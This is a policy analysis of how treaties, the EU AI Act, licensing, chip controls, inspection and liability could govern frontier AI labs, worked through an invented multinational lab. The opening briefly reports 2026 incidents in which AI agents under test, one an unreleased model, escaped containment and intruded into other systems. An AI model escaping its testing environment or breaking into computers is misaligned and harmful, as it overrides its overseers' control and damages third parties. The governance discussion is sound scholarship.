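The inquiry is a first test of how far the AI Act applies inside a laboratory (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Several lawyers think Article 2(8), which excludes pre-release research and testing, puts the incidents outside the Act. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support because it requires providers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that may stem from a model's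 development as well as from its sale and use.

The answer may differ for the two models in the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI described as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, testing it was not research before a market launch, and the exclusion would not obviously apply. But OpenAI's report identified the unreleased model as the main driver of the intrusion, and the company said it never meant to release that model. The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, but it defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

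The Commission probably has a good case over Sol but a weak one over the prototype. If the EU's courts took the narrow reading, a lab could keep its most dangerous models for internal use and have no obligations to the EU over how it contained them.

Article 55 also concerns risks "at Union level", which helps to explain why the Commission asked whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. The Commission is enforcing EU law against two companies and has no power to rule on what the United States owed other states. But if the replies identify a European victim, that victim's government would have the first piece of evidence it needs to raise the matter with the United States.

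## Which designs would hold a lab that works in several countries

The EU's AI Act covers a lab mainly through what the lab sells in Europe, so it is hard to apply to a model the lab never sells. Other rules could depend on a lab's nationality, its data centres, its chips or the harm it causes. Applying each rule to the same invented lab makes them easier to compare.

The lab has its registered office and most of its staff in state A. It trains its models in rented data centres in state B, and customers in state C provide 30 per cent of its $50 billion annual revenue. It publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its smaller models, so anyone can download and run them. It keeps its strongest model for its own staff, who use it to write code and plan research.

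### Criminal law and the arithmetic of fines

A treaty modelled on the Budapest Convention would require every party to criminalise dangerous conduct and leave enforcement to national prosecutors. It could borrow from Britain's offence of failing to prevent bribery and have each party punish any company that does business there and fails to stop its AI systems from breaking into computers. C could then prosecute the lab over a test in B. But C would act only after the damage was done, and most of the evidence would be in A and B. If A refused to help, C could fine the lab's local subsidiary but could not search its head office, and A might decline to extradite its managers.

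The usual punishment would therefore be a fine. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the size of the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Under the AI Act's ceiling of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, the lab's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

| Chance of paying the maximum fine | Expected cost to the lab |
|---|---|
| 5% | $75 million |
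| 10% | $150 million |
| 25% | $375 million |
| 50% | $750 million |
| 100% | $1.5 billion |

Suppose that skipping some safety tests lets the lab release a model a month early, which adds a tenth to that month's revenue of about $4.2 billion. Ignoring costs, the lab gains about $420 million, so even the maximum fine deters it only if the chance of paying is above 28 per cent. If regulators discover half of all violations and prove half of those, the chance is 25 per cent, and the lab still gains on average. The EU bases the maximum on the previous year's turnover, so if the lab's revenue has doubled in a year, the maximum is $750 million and the chance has to exceed 56 per cent.

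When a lab would gain more than $1.5 billion from a violation, the fine would not outweigh the gain even if it were certain, and a lab that expects to pull decisively ahead of its rivals may value a month's head start at far more than that. Excluding the lab from C for three months would be a much stronger threat, costing it $3.75 billion in revenue, but C's own businesses would lose the service too, so the lab might doubt that C would do it. Prison sentences for managers would not have to match the gain in money, but prosecutors would have to prove what each manager knew. Many companies obey the law without comparing gains and penalties, but a treaty about catastrophic risks should not depend on that.

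### A licence from the home state

Under a licensing treaty, A would have to approve the invented lab's work before it began. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests licensing each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the firm that trains it, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed firms and projects. The lab would also need A's approval as a firm, and it could use only licensed data centres in B.

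Governments could introduce this gradually. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a path on which companies first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually wait for permission. Regulators could also decide whether a company may release a model.

Because a licence is required before training, it covers the internal model, which rules about sales do not. It covers the published models only until their release, because A cannot recall copies from the rest of the world.

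The lab could most obviously avoid the rules as seabed miners do, by setting up a subsidiary in a state with weaker ones. State A, the lab's home, can prevent this by requiring a licence for any training its companies control, anywhere. If state B, which hosts the data centres, refuses to take part, A can still forbid its own lab to train there. If A refuses, B can bar the lab from data centres on its territory, but the lab can rent others elsewhere. The design therefore depends mostly on A, and other states have to trust A's regulator, as they trusted the American regulator to certify the Boeing 737 MAX.

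### Certifying states and closing markets

Trager and colleagues try to give state A a reason to be strict. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than firms, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators. To be certified, a state would have to adopt the international standards in its own law and show that it can enforce them. Certified states would refuse AI products from uncertified states and could also refuse to sell them chips.

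States often fail to punish each other because each would like another to bear the burden. Trager and colleagues would therefore let the organisation make enforcement a condition of certification, so a state that kept its market open to uncertified products would lose its certificate. They concede that the arrangement could break down if a few key markets left.

If A lost its certificate, the hypothetical lab would lose $15 billion a year in C and would probably press A's government to comply. Moving its registered office to a certified state would not help if the work stayed in A, because the rule covers the whole supply chain. The threat would be weaker if A were the largest market and had the best models, since closing C's market might then hurt C's businesses more than it hurt A.

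Closing C's market does little about the lab's internal model, because the lab does not sell it. C could threaten to block the lab's other products, but it would first have to know what the lab was doing in A and B. Certification helps only if the standards cover internal use and somebody checks that A enforces them. Closing the market would not affect a lab that lived on investors' money and sold nothing.

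Published weights escape control more simply. A user in C downloads the file once and runs it on a local machine, so C has no shipment to stop or service to cut off. C could forbid its companies to use the model and tell websites to remove it, but copies would still circulate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than goods and expect that export controls would have to change to cover it.

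### Trade limits on states that stay out

The best-known precedent for such pressure is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Under Article 4, parties had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Later, they also had to stop importing listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A state outside the treaty could avoid these limits by showing that it complied anyway.

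Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Its limits on trade with non-members probably helped, especially with exporters such as South Korea, which joined in 1992. But China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to help pay poorer countries' costs. Chemical companies also found substitutes at a tolerable price, whereas a government that wants the strongest AI models has no obvious substitute for them.

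The parties also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, and in 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' import ban would have the same difficulty, because it covers goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified states. If the lab's internal model wrote the software for a car, a customs officer in C could not tell by examining the car.

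Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 synthesis of research on treaties, by Steven Hoffman and others, as evidence that trade pressure works. The synthesis supports that claim only in part. The treaties that consistently achieved their aims were themselves about trade and finance. For treaties on subjects such as security and the environment, the synthesis found that enforcement mechanisms had the potential to improve results. This is encouraging, but it does not show that a trade ban would make an AI treaty work.

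### Control of chips and computing power

The lab's internal model needs thousands of advanced chips even if it never earns anything, and only a few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors for AI chips at about 90 per cent. TSMC is Taiwanese, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

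Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which states without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import advanced chips. A government could also stop any company that refused oversight from accumulating them. The agreement would need action from the governments with power over chip design and manufacture, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. The lab could not avoid these controls by moving its registered office, because it would still need the chips. But it could rent them in a state that already had plenty, or train across many small sites. If one essential supplier country refused to join, the lab could buy chips there. China could also refuse, and it has the beginnings of its own supply chain.

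Chip controls become weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 3.7 × 10²² in three years and 4 × 10²¹ in five. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to train that model with today's methods, 27 days with the methods expected in three years and about three days with those expected in five. Belfield says his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or if training spread across many sites.

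The incentive also depends on what a state gets for complying. A state that joined the Montreal Protocol could trade freely in the chemicals. American chip controls, however, are meant to counter China as well as to promote safety, and Trager and colleagues expect that a certificate would be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. B would have less reason to follow the safety rules if it could follow them all and still be denied chips.

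### Inspection

Inspectors could check in person what the lab does in country B. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that governments could immediately start inspecting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that no chips are removed. Most other verification methods need years of research.

Counting chips does not show what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre could log its work, and inspectors could rerun samples of it in a facility that both sides trust. A data centre could also link chips tightly within groups of, say, 128, but only loosely to chips outside the group. Each group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Some security chips that monitor an AI chip's activity might be ready to add to existing hardware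 within two years.

If state B cooperates, the lab could still try to hide its training by dividing it among many sites. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect great difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. If B refuses, inspectors cannot enter, and other states have to rely on satellite images, data on power use, informants and refusing to sell B more chips.

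Most of these methods are meant to detect forbidden training, but the intrusions of 2026 came from models that developers had already trained and were testing. An inspector who checked only the size of training runs would have noticed nothing wrong at OpenAI. Monitoring how a lab runs a finished model is harder. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep the weights inside a data centre and watch that data centre closely. This could work for the internal model but not for weights that the lab has published.

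The lab would also worry about its secrets. Trager and colleagues would have governments inspect their own leading firms, because international inspectors might learn valuable methods and pass them on. That is a sensible precaution, but it again leaves the decisive judgement to state A. States without the expertise to do this could ask the international organisation to monitor their firms.

Even with full access, an inspector could not certify that the model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's view that tests of AI models cannot yet give that assurance. Inspection is therefore better for checking whether a lab keeps to agreed limits than for deciding what the limits should be.

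### Liability without fault

If the lab causes damage despite all this, victims need someone who can pay. Under two treaties on civil nuclear power, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it was careful. Only the operator is liable, so victims do not have to work out which supplier was at fault. The operator must also hold insurance or other financial security. The courts of one state, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims, and the other states in the treaty must enforce those courts' judgments.

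A 1997 revision of the Vienna Convention on nuclear liability set the minimum compensation available at 300 million special drawing rights, an International Monetary Fund unit, or roughly $400 million. If the operator's insurance falls short, the state where the plant is located must pay the rest, up to the limit. A similar rule would fill part of the gap in the seabed regime, where damage can go uncompensated if the sponsoring state took due care and the contractor cannot pay.

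Suppose the lab's agent, running in B, shuts down hospitals in a fourth state, D, and does $2 billion of damage. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospitals would have to prove carelessness from records in A and B. Under the nuclear model, they would have to prove only that the lab's system caused the damage, but a $400 million limit on liability could leave them with $1.6 billion in losses. A higher limit would protect them better, if insurers were willing to cover a risk they find hard to price. The drafters would also have to choose between the courts of B, where the machines are, and those of D, where the victims are.

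For the internal model, the lab is clearly the operator. It is harder to decide who the operator is when the weights are published. If it is the person who runs the model, victims may be left with a defendant who has no money. If it is the developer, the developer has to insure against what strangers do with the model, and might stop publishing weights. Governments that value open models for research and competition would probably resist such a rule.

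The lab could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the treaty required insurance or a guarantee from the parent company. If A did not join the treaty, its courts would not have to enforce a judgment against the lab, but C's courts could enforce it against the lab's property in C if C had joined. The Soviet Union belonged to neither nuclear liability convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and foreign victims received nothing under them. Liability also gives the lab no added reason to prevent the worst outcomes, because a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over costs it no more than one that bankrupts it once.

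### How much of the lab each design reaches

The table shows what each design could reach if every state cooperated.

| Design | Training | Sales | Published weights | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | After harm | After harm | Hard to trace | After harm |
| Home-state licence | Yes | Yes | Before release only | Yes |
| Market closure and trade limits | Through pressure on A and B | Yes | No | Through pressure on A and B |
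| Chip controls | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Inspection | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Operator liability | After harm | After harm | Depends who counts as operator | After harm |

A licence from A reaches furthest, but it is the easiest design for one government to defeat. Other states can put pressure on A mainly through chip controls and market closure. For published weights, the only strong control is a decision before release, because all the others take effect too late.

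### Whether the lab could leave

Research on other industries suggests that governments often exaggerate the risk that companies will move to avoid regulation, a risk that sometimes makes them hesitate to regulate. In a 2017 review of studies on environmental rules, the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found small effects on where firms put their plants, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Money moves more easily than plants, and Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma found in 2012 that banks had shifted funds to countries with lighter regulation. The effect was much stronger where the destination was a developed country that protected property and creditors well.

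An AI lab's staff and software can move like money, but its data centres are tied to land and electricity like a steelworks. Changing states is therefore harder for any lab than changing flags is for a shipowner, who keeps the same ship and customers.

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the Californian AI-safety group Redwood Research, goes further and argues that the president could stop a lab from leaving. The government can forbid moving controlled chips abroad because that counts as an export. A separate emergency-powers law lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if he declares an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Neither step needs a vote in Congress. Smugglers typically move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier lab would have to move millions. A lab that left its chips behind would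 also lose access to American banks and investors.

One reply is that the lab could transfer its headquarters without moving its chips and rent American data centres from abroad. Redwood Research answers that the lab would still depend on the government it had tried to escape. Another reply is that Washington has allowed sales of advanced chips to China, so it may not be as protective as the argument assumes. Redwood Research thinks the cases differ because American companies profit from chip sales but would gain nothing from a lab's departure.

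The legal position on weights is less certain. The emergency-powers law exempts informational materials, and in 2020 American courts relied partly on that exemption to block a ban on TikTok. A lab could argue that a file of weights is information too. But the government used export-control directives to restrict two Anthropic models in 2026, so it evidently believes it can control models directly.

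Redwood Research is probably right that a lab could not leave suddenly against the president's will. A gradual shift is harder to stop, because the lab could build each new data centre abroad and let the old ones age. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, written in early 2026, Leicht considers the countries that might welcome a lab. The US defense secretary had just announced that he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military contractors, and some Europeans hoped the company would move.

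Leicht thought this unrealistic. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into service, while the EU's public AI supercomputers had about 57,000 accelerators. Anthropic also wanted to go public in the United States before OpenAI. Leicht advised allied governments to attract part of the labs' computing gradually, so that they would gain some influence over the companies and the supply of AI.

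If countries followed Leicht's advice, more of them would become like state B, with machines on their soil and power over those machines. That would help a treaty based on data centres, but it would also give the lab more places to go if one country became strict.

The evidence on exit mostly favours a home state that wants to regulate. A can require a licence without much fear that the lab will leave, though it may still fear that rivals elsewhere will overtake it. If A does not want to cooperate with other states, the rules that keep a lab at home could also keep foreign inspectors out. Scher and colleagues note that American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export.

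### What the current treaty drafts would require

Researchers have drafted several AI treaties, but no government is publicly known to have adopted one as a negotiating text. Most of the drafts base their rules on the amount of computation used in training. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, mostly well below the 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. They propose their own treaty, under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit a lab's models, security and management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The auditors would deal directly with the company, but a pause ordered from abroad would bind the invented lab only if A or B had given it legal force.

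The most complete text comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligent AI likely to kill everyone. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspection. Private owners could keep their data centres, so the draft would control companies without nationalising them.

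Like the other treaties, the draft puts its duties on states. Each party would have to "prohibit and prevent" forbidden research by any entity in its jurisdiction, wording close to Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, and create an agency to penalise violators. In an example from the commentary, which is close to the invented lab, a company in one state hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each state is responsible for the part within its reach. This is an improvement on treaties that leave states to blame each other.

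The draft's main weakness is that its Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China and would act by consensus. Surprise inspections would need the Council's approval, so either country could block one at its own labs. Either could also block a finding that it had been careless. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Both countries would also run their own verification, which partly makes up for this, but gathering intelligence about a rival's lab doesn't give a country the right to enter it.

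If a state did not join, parties would normally refuse to sell it AI chips. As a last resort, the draft treaty would let them sabotage or attack facilities developing superintelligence, including in states that had not joined. A treaty cannot authorise that by itself, because the UN Charter takes precedence over other agreements and allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The draft relies on a right to self-defence before an attack has happened, which many governments reject.

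The designs have very different withdrawal clauses. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A state determined to leave would have little reason to comply, but without this rule the hypothetical lab could prepare a forbidden training run during the notice period and start it the day state A left.

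Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months for withdrawal. He imagines an outsider that has just obtained enough chips to catch up with the parties, who would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, he notes, took about four months. His recommended period is shorter than the notice required by most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. A short period protects a party against outsiders but gives the remaining parties less protection against one that leaves, so no single length serves both purposes.

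None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed specified conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which development could safely resume. Companies would try to influence those conditions, and if they expected a limit to expire on a known date, they could prepare while they waited. The invented lab could collect data, reserve chips in B and schedule its largest training run for the day after the limit expired.
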